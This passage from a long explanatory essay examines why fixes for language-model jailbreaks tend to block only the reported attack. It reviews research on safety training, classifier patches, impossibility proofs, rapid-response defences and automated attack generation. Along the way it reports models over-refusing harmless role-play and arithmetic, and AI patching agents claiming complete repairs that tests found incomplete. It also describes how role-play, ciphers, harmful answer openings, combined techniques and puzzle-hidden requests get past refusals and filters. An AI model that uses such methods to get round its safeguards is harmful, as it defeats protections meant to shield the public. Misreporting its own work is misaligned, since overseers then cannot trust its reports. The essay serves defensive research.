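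However, graders score one technique at a time. If ten researchers report ten awkward variants of the same weakness, each may receive a low grade, and only a reviewer who uses the discretion to combine open findings will treat them as one serious problem. A patch can also lower a jailbreak's grade without fixing the weakness. If the developer blocks the best-known version, the remaining versions take more skill to use and are harder to find, so they score lower on two of the four axes. A finder who responsibly keeps a jailbreak secret also lowers its discoverability score, and with it the urgency of a fix.

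The rule about capability gain creates a larger difficulty, because the scale measures a jailbreak's danger on today's model, while the danger of a family of jailbreaks depends partly on future models. Suppose the hobbyist's rephrasing worked for every well-known flaw in every old program. It would be very broad but still CJS-0, because scanners detect all those flaws too, and a developer following the scale could reasonably leave it unpatched. If the next model can find flaws that no scanner detects, and its safeguards share the old weakness, the same rephrasing might give users access to that ability on the day of release.

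Ranking should still help developers respond faster to the most severe jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations for these as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Such an emergency response will naturally focus on the reported technique. 0DIN's formula gives developers more reason to look at what a group of jailbreaks has in common, but it leaves out whether the output would help an attacker do anything new, so a jailbreak that applies broadly but does little harm can outrank a dangerous one that applies narrowly. To encourage developers to fix whole families of jailbreaks, a scale would have to grade the shared weakness along with all its known variants, and graders would have to grade it again for each more capable model.

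## Why a fix blocks the reported attack and little beyond it

Deadlines and worries about customers push developers towards narrow fixes. Even without these pressures, developers would struggle to fix a whole family of jailbreaks, because of how models learn to refuse and what a patch changes in a model.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most later explanations start from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training.

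Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unnatural way. Earlier training penalised the model for both, so it sometimes fails to refuse.

The conflict is part of the training itself. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training builds, learned by maximising roughly

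reward for preferred answers − λ × drift from the original model + μ × skill at predicting ordinary text

where λ and μ are weights that the developer chooses. The last two terms keep the model fluent and useful, but they also pull against refusals that the original model would have found unlikely. Making the model larger does not remove them.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand kinds of request that it has not been trained to refuse. The gap arises because a model learns its abilities from a large, varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one. The ciphers and rare languages described earlier exploit this gap, and scale can widen it. For example, attacks that used one common text encoding failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read the encoding, but GPT-4 could read it and answered some of the harmful requests.

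Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, so safety training had probably already targeted these requests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. The best single method on GPT-4, a combination of simpler ones, got it to answer 94%, and the best on Claude got it to answer 84%. Each model answered every request under at least one method. To test their explanation, the researchers kept the form of two attacks but removed the part that was supposed to create the conflict. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other.

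That is decent evidence that competing objectives explain those two attacks. It is weaker evidence that they explain jailbreaks in general, because the researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models and said their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two faults as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

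Combining attack techniques makes the coverage problem much worse. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a model trained to refuse each technique alone may never have encountered most of these combinations in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that techniques that mostly failed individually against one small open-weight model succeeded far more often when combined, though the study used only 70 prompts.

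### Shallow safety training

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked where safety training makes a difference in the response. They compared versions of two small models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, with and without safety training.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which tells how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the trained model gives each possible next token *w* a probability *p*(*w*) and the untrained one gives it *q*(*w*), the divergence at that position is

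Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero where the two models agree. When Qi and colleagues ran both versions over harmful answers, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

Another experiment shows that changing only the first few words of a model's answers can make it look safe. Before safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal, these rates fell to as little as 2.1% and 1.0%. People rarely write a refusal and then help anyway, so even a model without safety training usually continues the refusal. When the researchers instead supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models'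 rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to help with a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover. They therefore added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which made the models more robust against several common attacks.

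Both models are now old. Later work has revised some of the findings but mostly confirms that ordinary training concentrates on the opening of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that this happens with all the usual training methods, because early tokens influence everything that follows and so receive the strongest corrections. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also attributes the effect to token-by-token writing, and warns of weaknesses beyond the opening. It argues that a model that starts with a refusal still needs training to keep refusing through the rest of the response.

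Developers can, however, change how far into an answer safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every position. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one, and the models trained in stages were safer when an answer started out unsafe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it decides whether to answer. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. This removes the dependence on a few opening words but makes safety depend heavily on the assessment being right.

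Models that reason at length before answering need a different explanation. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used probes to track the intention to refuse during this reasoning. In many poorly aligned models, the probes showed that the model had recognised a harmful request and intended to refuse it throughout the reasoning, but the refusal signal dropped sharply just before the answer began. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing within the response itself. The model's internal state indicated harm more clearly as a harmful answer went on, but the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the model's turn.

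In many cases the model already recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that a repair aimed at the examples with the steepest drop in refusal matched ordinary safety training with only 1.7% of the data. Such a repair could help against attacks that look nothing alike, provided they all work by stopping the model from refusing requests it recognises as harmful.

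That link may also be fragile. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which reviews recent studies of models' internals, Huang and colleagues traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that carry information between words). Chen and colleagues found that 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the effect, and Kazemi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards through a single neuron. An attacker needs the model's weights to use such findings directly, but many differently worded prompts may well disturb the same small mechanism.

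### What a patch does to a learned boundary

A safety classifier represents each text as a long list of numbers, which are its coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Training draws a boundary through that space between texts to block and texts to allow. A model's own tendency to refuse also amounts to a boundary, though a less tidy one.

When a developer retrains a classifier on examples of a reported jailbreak, training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors on those examples. This changes how it classifies them and other texts that share the features it has learned to detect. The training procedure doesn't isolate the reason the jailbreak worked.

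For example, a made-up classifier scores texts for harmful subject matter and blocks anything that scores 7 or more. A plainly worded harmful request scores 10. The same request scores 4 inside a role-play, because the story hides part of the subject, and 2 in a cipher. After someone reports the role-play, the developer retrains the classifier, which learns to add 4 points for role-play wording. The reported attack now scores 8 and is blocked, but the cipher version still scores 2 and gets through. The added points also raise a harmless detective game from 3 to 7, so its players start getting refusals.

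The classifier learned to treat role-play as suspicious, rather than to look for a harmful request beneath the disguise, because role-play was the easiest way to separate the new examples from everything else. The developer can push it toward detecting the request itself with more varied examples, including harmless role-play that it should allow and harmful requests in disguises nobody has reported yet, but has to obtain those examples first.

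How far a patch reaches therefore depends on which texts the classifier or model treats as alike, and these are not always the ones a person would expect. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) report a small test in which GPT-4o refused a request for help with breaking into a car in English, and a similar request in Japanese, but answered a prompt that involved both languages. They suggest that its safety training had covered each language separately but never the two together.

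### The price of narrow and broad fixes

A broader fix can also block harmless requests, as happened with Claude v1.3. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including some that worked well on GPT-4. Claude also refused when they put a harmless request inside the same role-plays. Other kinds of attack still got through, and at least one method worked for every harmful request on their list. One harmless control request is too little to give a false positive rate, but it shows that the role-play itself triggered the refusal, largely regardless of what the user wanted. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 behaved similarly, refusing simple arithmetic inside known jailbreak prompts.

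A broad fix made on the first day would block many harmless requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives 100,000 role-play requests a day, and 500 of them are attacks. A popular persona appears in 300 of the attacks and in 200 harmless requests. A filter for that persona stops the 300 attacks and blocks the 200 harmless requests. A filter for all role-play stops the other 200 attacks as well, but blocks 99,500 harmless requests, which is about 500 more for each additional attack stopped. A better classifier could lower that number by recognizing most of the harmless role-play, but building one takes time and examples, and both are scarce in the week after a report.

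Narrow fixes look cheap by comparison, until they pile up. As an illustration, take 20 filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests, and assume that their mistakes are independent. A harmless request passes one filter with probability 0.999 and all 20 with probability 0.999²⁰, which is about 0.980. Together the filters block

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.98%

of harmless requests, or some 198,000 out of 10 million a day. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests in a day has about a one-in-three chance of at least one refusal. With 100 filters the share of blocked requests rises to about 9.5%.

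Real filters are unlikely to be independent. If all 20 made mistakes on the same requests, the combined error rate would stay at 0.1%, or 10,000 requests a day. If their mistakes never overlapped, it would be exactly 2%. Filters for related attacks probably share many mistakes, so the true rate should fall somewhere in between, but developers do not publish the figures needed to determine it.

Developers can also retrain one classifier on all the attacks collected so far, as Piet and colleagues did every week, instead of stacking separate filters. This saves computation and may remove some duplicate mistakes. But where attacks and ordinary requests look alike to the classifier, blocking more attacks still means blocking more ordinary requests. Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5, for example, stopped nearly all uses of one technique but also flagged more routine debugging.

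A series of narrow fixes therefore spreads the burden on customers over many releases, so each fix seems minor, while a broad fix imposes its whole burden at once. Someone who approves patches one at a time will tend to choose the narrow fix, even where a single broad one would have burdened customers less in the long run.

### The comparison with software patches

People in computer security call this habit "penetrate and patch", which means letting attackers or testers find holes in a finished system and closing them one by one. The old objection is that the owner learns nothing about the holes nobody has found, and that a poorly designed system has an almost endless supply of them.

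Williams-King and colleagues apply the objection to safety training, arguing that defenders of language models mainly react by patching the particular attack they have seen. Developers also add safety late, after a model has learned its abilities, much as engineers had to retrofit security onto the internet. New attacks take far less effort than new defences. Bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks, and one stock phrase overrode app builders' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months before the company announced a remedy in July 2024.

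Their main example of a better way is memory safety. In older programming languages such as C, a program can write more data into a space in memory than it holds, and the excess may overwrite something important. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades, and they still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. A patch to one program adds a check on the length of the data. Unlike a patch to a classifier, this check stops every input that is too long, whatever it contains, because it removes the cause of the error in that part of the program. In newer languages such as Rust, the compiler rejects code that could make the error unless a programmer has deliberately marked the passage as unsafe, so the whole class of flaws disappears from the rest of the program.

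Language models do not firmly separate instructions from data, a weakness similar to the one behind many memory attacks. The developer's rules and the user's text reach the model as one stream of words, and any part of it can act as a command. OpenAI has trained its models to rank instructions by source, but this learned behavior does not provide the kind of guarantee a compiler does.

The comparison with software bugs fails in several places. A programmer can write an exact rule for a length check, but nobody can write one for harm, especially in dual-use work such as security. Fixing a memory error also takes nothing away from users, because no one wanted the program to behave that way. Many jailbreaks, however, use abilities that customers pay for, such as playing a character or reading a rare language. Removing those abilities would stop the attacks that depend on them, but customers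 would lose the abilities too.

Other differences favour the developers of hosted models. A software company has to wait for its customers to install a patch, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. A company that runs its own model changes it for everyone at once, keeps the new safeguards secret and can watch who is probing them.

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled designs, such as systems that attach a mathematical proof of safety to each proposed action. They concede that concepts such as human intentions are hard to express mathematically, and no developer has yet released a general-purpose model with such proofs. Even so, additional layers of classifiers and wide safety margins have made universal jailbreaks much rarer for the best-protected models. This counts against the strong form of the prediction,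 though people still find narrow jailbreaks.

Software patches are also less effective than the contrast suggests. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set AI agents against each other in five pieces of software whose flaws had no published fix. One agent repaired the code, and another, which could read the repair, attacked again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

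That figure overstates how often attackers got around a working patch, because an attacker also won whenever the repair failed to build or broke the software's normal functions. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely. In one, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but after the attacking agent read the patch, a later test showed a successful attack. A separate count better indicates what a narrow repair leaves open. In 92 of 524 intervals (18%), at least one other known attack still worked after the defender had stopped the original one. Some of these intervals covered unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so they are not independent.

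The agents also often misjudged their own work. They claimed a complete repair in 12 scored cases on the unpublished flaws, but external tests found nine of those repairs incomplete. These results all concern patches written by machines, and experienced programmers may do better. Still, even when a flaw has a removable cause, whoever writes the patch may not find it. A programmer who does find it can fix the flaw permanently, whereas a developer who retrains a classifier has no comparable way to know that the fix is complete.

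### What the impossibility results assume

Some researchers have tried to prove that safeguards of certain kinds must fail. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. They describe the model as a mixture,

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

where *P*₋ is a badly behaved part, *P*₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes α small. Their theorem needs α to be above zero. It also needs the two parts to be distinguishable: each sentence typical of the bad part must on average be more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by a factor whose logarithm is at least β. Finally, the bad part has to stay bad whatever the prompt.

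The argument resembles the way a listener identifies a speaker. Before the prompt, the odds that the text comes from the bad part are about α to 1. Every sentence in the bad part's style multiplies these odds by roughly *e*^β. However small α is, enough such sentences make the bad part the likelier source, and the model carries on accordingly. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

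sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's.

Experiments with the Llama family suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/α) at 20, β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives an attack prompt of about 2.4 sentences. An α of *e*⁻²⁰ means the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. If a patch made that weight a thousand times smaller, ln(1/α) would grow by only 6.9, and the attacker would need about 0.7 of a sentence more. Sampling 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds ln(100)/β, or less than half a sentence. On these assumptions, making a behaviour rarer does little to protect against someone who already has the right prompt.

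The researchers also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B. They could not extract the model's actual bad part, so they trained a copy to misbehave and used that instead. The original model's behaviour turned bad after roughly the predicted three sentences. The tests covered only mild behaviours, such as disagreeableness, so it is unknown whether the estimates carry over to weapons or cyberattacks. Based on hints in the experiments, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes the bad part rarer but easier to tell apart from the rest of the model, which would help attackers.

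The theorem does not cover classifiers, which can block a prompt or an answer even when the model misbehaves. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise every prompt that leads to harm.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when a number is squared *t* times in a row and the result is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The solver has to do the squarings one after another, but the maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. Suppose *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, the starting number is 2 and *t* = 10. The solver does ten squarings, which raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The maker first replaces that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11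 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then needs only two squarings to get the same answer, 2⁴ = 16. The gap becomes enormous when the primes are hundreds of digits long and *t* is very large.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle in a prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but any filter without enough time to solve it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that harmless prompts are varied enough for the attacker's prompt to blend in. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals.

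The proof uses a model built to look for such puzzles and obey what it finds in them. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned up later in practice, citing a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. The practical lesson is similar to one that Wei and colleagues drew from ciphers, which is that a filter cannot judge a message it cannot read. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

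This argument applies only partly to probes, which read the model's internal state while it works and so may benefit from whatever the model has already deciphered. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters outside the model, and their theorem doesn't establish how well a probe could do.

A separate theorem covers filters on the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is extremely hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that covertly excludes certain customers. Ordinary misuse seems easier to filter, because an attacker who wants working instructions usually must be able to recognise them.

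Neither paper estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues prove that a short prompt exists by constructing it with a model that already misbehaves in the desired way. An outsider attacking a hosted model may not have such a model and would then have to search for a prompt. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differ more than two hundredfold between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, and neither theorem predicts or rules out that gap. The proofs also leave out defenses outside the model, such as identity checks and account bans. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts to find and the developer closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, the attacker needs 100 accounts, however short the successful prompt is.

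## Blocking a whole family from a few examples

A developer who accepts that people will keep finding jailbreaks can still shorten the time each one works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose watching for new jailbreaks and using the first few examples of each to block the whole family, rather than looking for a defence that never fails. They point out that attackers publicly broke some of the most advanced defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on a similar weakness in image recognition brought little progress.

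In the first days after a report a developer has very few examples, so Peng and colleagues get a language model to write more.

### How the method and its benchmark work

The developer gives a language model one successful jailbreak. The model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 such attempts per strategy with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. Many of the variants were poor copies, and some contained only harmless requests, but the set was still useful for training.

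To test the method, they built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. It uses six attack strategies, which cover most of the families described earlier: requests nested inside another task, conflicting instructions, very long contexts, gradual conversations, ciphers, and prompts that an attacking model rewords until one works. They ran each strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplies the examples the developer sees. The second tests the same strategies on new requests. The third tests altered versions, such as a different cipher, a longer context or added misspellings, to imitate attackers who adjust an old jailbreak after a patch.

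The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind an input classifier called Llama Guard 2. A judge model decided which attacks had succeeded. The researchers measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT. WildChat's makers had filtered out inappropriate content.

The benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. This is realistic if a thorough check is too slow or expensive to run on every answer before sending it. The developer can still run the check later on stored conversations and use the results to improve the faster classifier.

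### Five defences compared

Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using the examples and their variants.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on jailbreaks, variants and harmless prompts | Best on both the same strategies and altered versions |
| Regex | Blocks prompts that match text patterns, which a model writes to fit the known jailbreaks | More than a 15-fold reduction on the same strategies, but much weaker on altered versions |
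| Embedding | Trains a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on altered versions |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to each new prompt | Held up better on altered versions than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt, written to neutralise similar jailbreaks | Sometimes better on altered versions than on the originals, but gained little from more variants |

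With one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the same strategies and 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions. The regex result shows that retesting on the original attack can mislead, because a text pattern can block nearly every copy of a prompt and still miss close variants.

Much of the defense's success came from the variants. After guard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12% without the variants and about 1.3% with the full set. The researchers repeated the single example to keep the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not volume. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, and not every step up helped.

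All five defences made the system refuse more WildChat queries, though guard fine-tuning added very few refusals. With guard fine-tuning, users who write other kinds of prompts could see more refusals than this test found. The harmless prompts used in training also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues think the classifier partly got better at handling that collection.

The reductions were also measured on attacks the researchers generated in advance, so no attacker could react to the defense. The altered versions were the researchers' own guesses at how people would adapt. They warn that someone who knew the method might design attacks to exploit its peculiarities. Every altered version was also related to a strategy the classifier had already been shown, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure how well the method blocks an entirely new family.

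### Evidence since 2024

Anthropic, which helped fund the original work, repeated the test on attacks written by people. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. The company split them by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

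This test is closer to real use than the benchmark because the classifier faced attacks that people wrote later. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many testers probably kept using the same ideas, and none of them was responding to the retrained classifier. The downside of retraining was also clearer, with false positives on one set of graduate-level biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would likely reduce them.

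Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the method among the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released that May. It's less clear how well the method has worked on live systems. Anthropic's account of the June 2026 patch for Fable 5 doesn't mention generated variants or give a figure for altered versions of the technique Amazon reported.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which human players attacked one another's defences with prompt injections. After a breach, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time if the player left the defence unchanged, and less often if the player changed it. The main comparison, based on 203 breaches, also tracked how the same families did against other players, which makes it less likely that the attacks had simply become weaker. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the result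 suggests that a defender can learn something about a whole family from one breach.

### How much a shorter window helps

A simple model shows what developers gain from speed. If a jailbreak succeeds *r* times a day, and the developer takes *d* days to detect it and *f* days to fix it, the number of successful misuses before the patch is roughly

*r* × (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day. A total delay of ten days allows 500 successes, and a delay of two days allows 100.

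However, if the patch misses 1% of attempts and attackers keep trying at the same pace, they still succeed about 180 times a year, which is more than the 100 successes in the two days before the patch. If they switch to altered versions of the attack and the patch reduces those successes only 15-fold, they succeed about 3.3 times a day and reach another 100 within a month. A developer that already responds within a few days may therefore gain more from improving the coverage of its patches than from responding a day sooner.

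Real attackers' pace varies. Many will give up after a patch, which makes these estimates of leakage too high. Before a patch, use may grow quickly as a jailbreak spreads. If there is one success on the first day and the number doubles daily, there will be 3 successes in total after two days and 1,023 after ten, so early detection matters far more than the simple formula implies. Two of the four scores in Anthropic's draft severity scale, ease of weaponization and discoverability, are meant to estimate how quickly a jailbreak will lead to real harm.

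How often new jailbreaks appear also matters. Anthropic predicted in its 2025 safeguards report that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each one works for two days, the prediction holds as long as new ones appear at least 10 to 20 days apart, and if each works for ten days, they have to appear at least 50 to 100 days apart. Anthropic's later red-teaming, which found no universal jailbreak, suggests that the intervals can be long. Rapid response therefore works best when the safeguards are already hard to break.

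### Whether the developer sees the attack

A developer can start on a fix only after it notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues are most hopeful where the people who find jailbreaks are mostly well-meaning and use much the same methods as criminals. Developers can then learn of a method through bug bounties before it does much damage. If someone keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly, the model can stay vulnerable for longer, and the developer has to find the attack in its own traffic.

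Blocking a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples is hard for a classifier trained on known jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from its training data. Among attacks that had produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

They also built a second system, called active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. The system picks out conversations with harmful answers and separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request. It then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the exploit a universal jailbreak. It requires several kinds because a model sometimes ignores the substituted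 request and answers the original one again, in which case the answers all contain the same kind of harm.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks that the detector had mostly missed. It works less well on narrow jailbreaks, which fail when the request changes, and it can't start until it detects a harmful answer. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10 million harmless prompts daily. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who can then add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

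Any such search needs stored conversations, but customers in regulated industries found Fable 5's 30-day retention hard to accept, and Anthropic changed its policy less than three months after launch. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, due to roll out from autumn 2026, which lets business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's software searches the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring use without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

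These arrangements protect privacy but could slow patches. A bank's security team may stop an intruder using the bank's account, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the jailbreak would reach the people who retrain the classifiers. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is also letting eligible organisations use Fable models with no data retention for their own internal applications. Few jailbreakers have access to those applications, though Anthropic says some misuse involves stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring.

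Anthropic plans to monitor its reporting channels around the clock. This should shorten the delay after someone reports a jailbreak, but it won't help with jailbreaks that nobody reports.

### How long a fix takes

Training is now a small part of the delay. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says it needs 30 to 40 minutes to produce a new classifier from generated variants and one to two hours to evaluate it. Putting the classifier into production can then take days. The company says it can often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need new defences that take weeks to months.

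The Fable 5 case took longer than that range. Nineteen days passed between the government's directive and the model's return to the public, including time to review evidence and negotiate with officials. Nobody could exploit the jailbreak during those days because Anthropic had switched the model off. Taking a model offline ends the exposure immediately, but few developers will do it voluntarily except in an emergency.

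A fast training method also doesn't help if nobody uses it. The loophole that LayerX reported stayed open for weeks. In the prompt-injection game, players who changed a breached defence did so in a median of 2.9 hours, but after a breach, the defence's owner returned to the game within seven days only 27% of the time.

Responding quickly matters most when a new family of jailbreaks appears. Piet and colleagues found that monthly retraining handled the gradual changes in handwritten jailbreaks during 2023 as well as weekly retraining did, provided the first detector had a full month of human-labelled data.

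### When one success is enough

The exposure model counts all successes as equally harmful. That is reasonable for spam or abusive text, where stopping 400 of 500 misuses prevents most of the damage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm. Rapid response is better suited to harms that require a long series of exchanges, or to attackers who first try a jailbreak on something trivial, which warns the developer.

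After consulting experts, Anthropic assumes that people without specialist training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Its case for relying on rapid response against weapons misuse depends on this assumption, because a jailbreak that worked for two days would leave such people without help when later steps went wrong. Anthropic admits that this is uncertain, since someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model. It also says that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance.

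The assumption looks weaker in cybersecurity. If a jailbreak leads a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, the attacker still knows about the flaw after the developer blocks the jailbreak. Reviewers using Anthropic's severity scale may raise the rating in such a case, which can speed up the response but can't undo what the attacker has learned. For harms like these, the developer has to prevent the first successful jailbreak or limit what an attacker can do with it.

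### Why the approach fails for open weights

Rapid response works only when users reach the model through the developer. When people run published weights on their own computers, the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. Users can also leave out the safety classifier, because it is a separate program. The developer can't patch these copies, so their time to fix in the exposure model is unlimited, however quickly someone reports a jailbreak.

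Two of the three models in RapidResponseBench had open weights, but the researchers kept both behind a classifier they controlled. Their results therefore apply to a company that hosts an open model for its customers, but not to someone who downloads it. A developer can train the next version to resist the jailbreak, but attackers can keep using the old one they downloaded.

Theft would have the same effect on a closed model. Anthropic's safeguards report considers an attacker who steals the weights and runs the model without its classifiers. No later patch would reach the stolen copy, so the report relies on security measures to prevent the theft. A developer that intends to publish weights has to build any protection against jailbreaks into the model before release, and even then users can train the refusals away.

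## How attacks are generated automatically

Unlike rapid response, attack synthesis starts before anybody has used a jailbreak. A program writes attacks, tries them on the model and keeps those that work. Researchers had built most of the basic methods by 2024 and tested them on models that developers have since replaced, so that work is now mainly of historical interest. Newer systems combine the same methods and need less human help.

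### A search with four parts

The search needs a set of forbidden goals, such as getting advice on money laundering. A generator, usually a language model, turns each goal into a prompt. The target, the model or system under test, answers the prompt. A judge model reads the answer and decides whether the attack succeeded. In most setups, the verdict goes back to the generator and influences what it tries next.

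Each part limits what the search can find. The search will not find attacks for a harm that is missing from the goals. A generator that writes only role-plays will expose only weaknesses to role-play, and a search against the model alone does not test the classifiers that will later be added. If the judge is too lenient, the results will include many attacks that did not work.

Language models can supply the goals too. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turned more than 5,000 existing prompts into specific goals. A model also wrote a test for each goal, such as whether the answer explains in detail how to commit a particular crime. Getting a varied list of goals was easy because they did not have to work as attacks, but turning them into attacks that were both effective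 and varied was much harder.

### Collapse onto one tactic

The simplest objective is expected success, the share of generated attacks that the judge accepts. A generator trained on this alone tends to keep using one tactic, because once it finds one that works, repeating it scores higher than trying anything else.

A search that has collapsed onto one tactic can still look very productive. Suppose one search finds 1,000 successful attacks, of which 950 share a tactic and the other 50 are divided equally among five more. Another search finds only 100, spread evenly over 20 tactics. The first has ten times as many successes but finds 6 tactics instead of 20, and five of those six have only 10 examples each. One way to account for this imbalance is to divide 1 by the sum of the tactics' squared shares, which gives the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied. This is about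 1.1 for the first search and 20 for the second.

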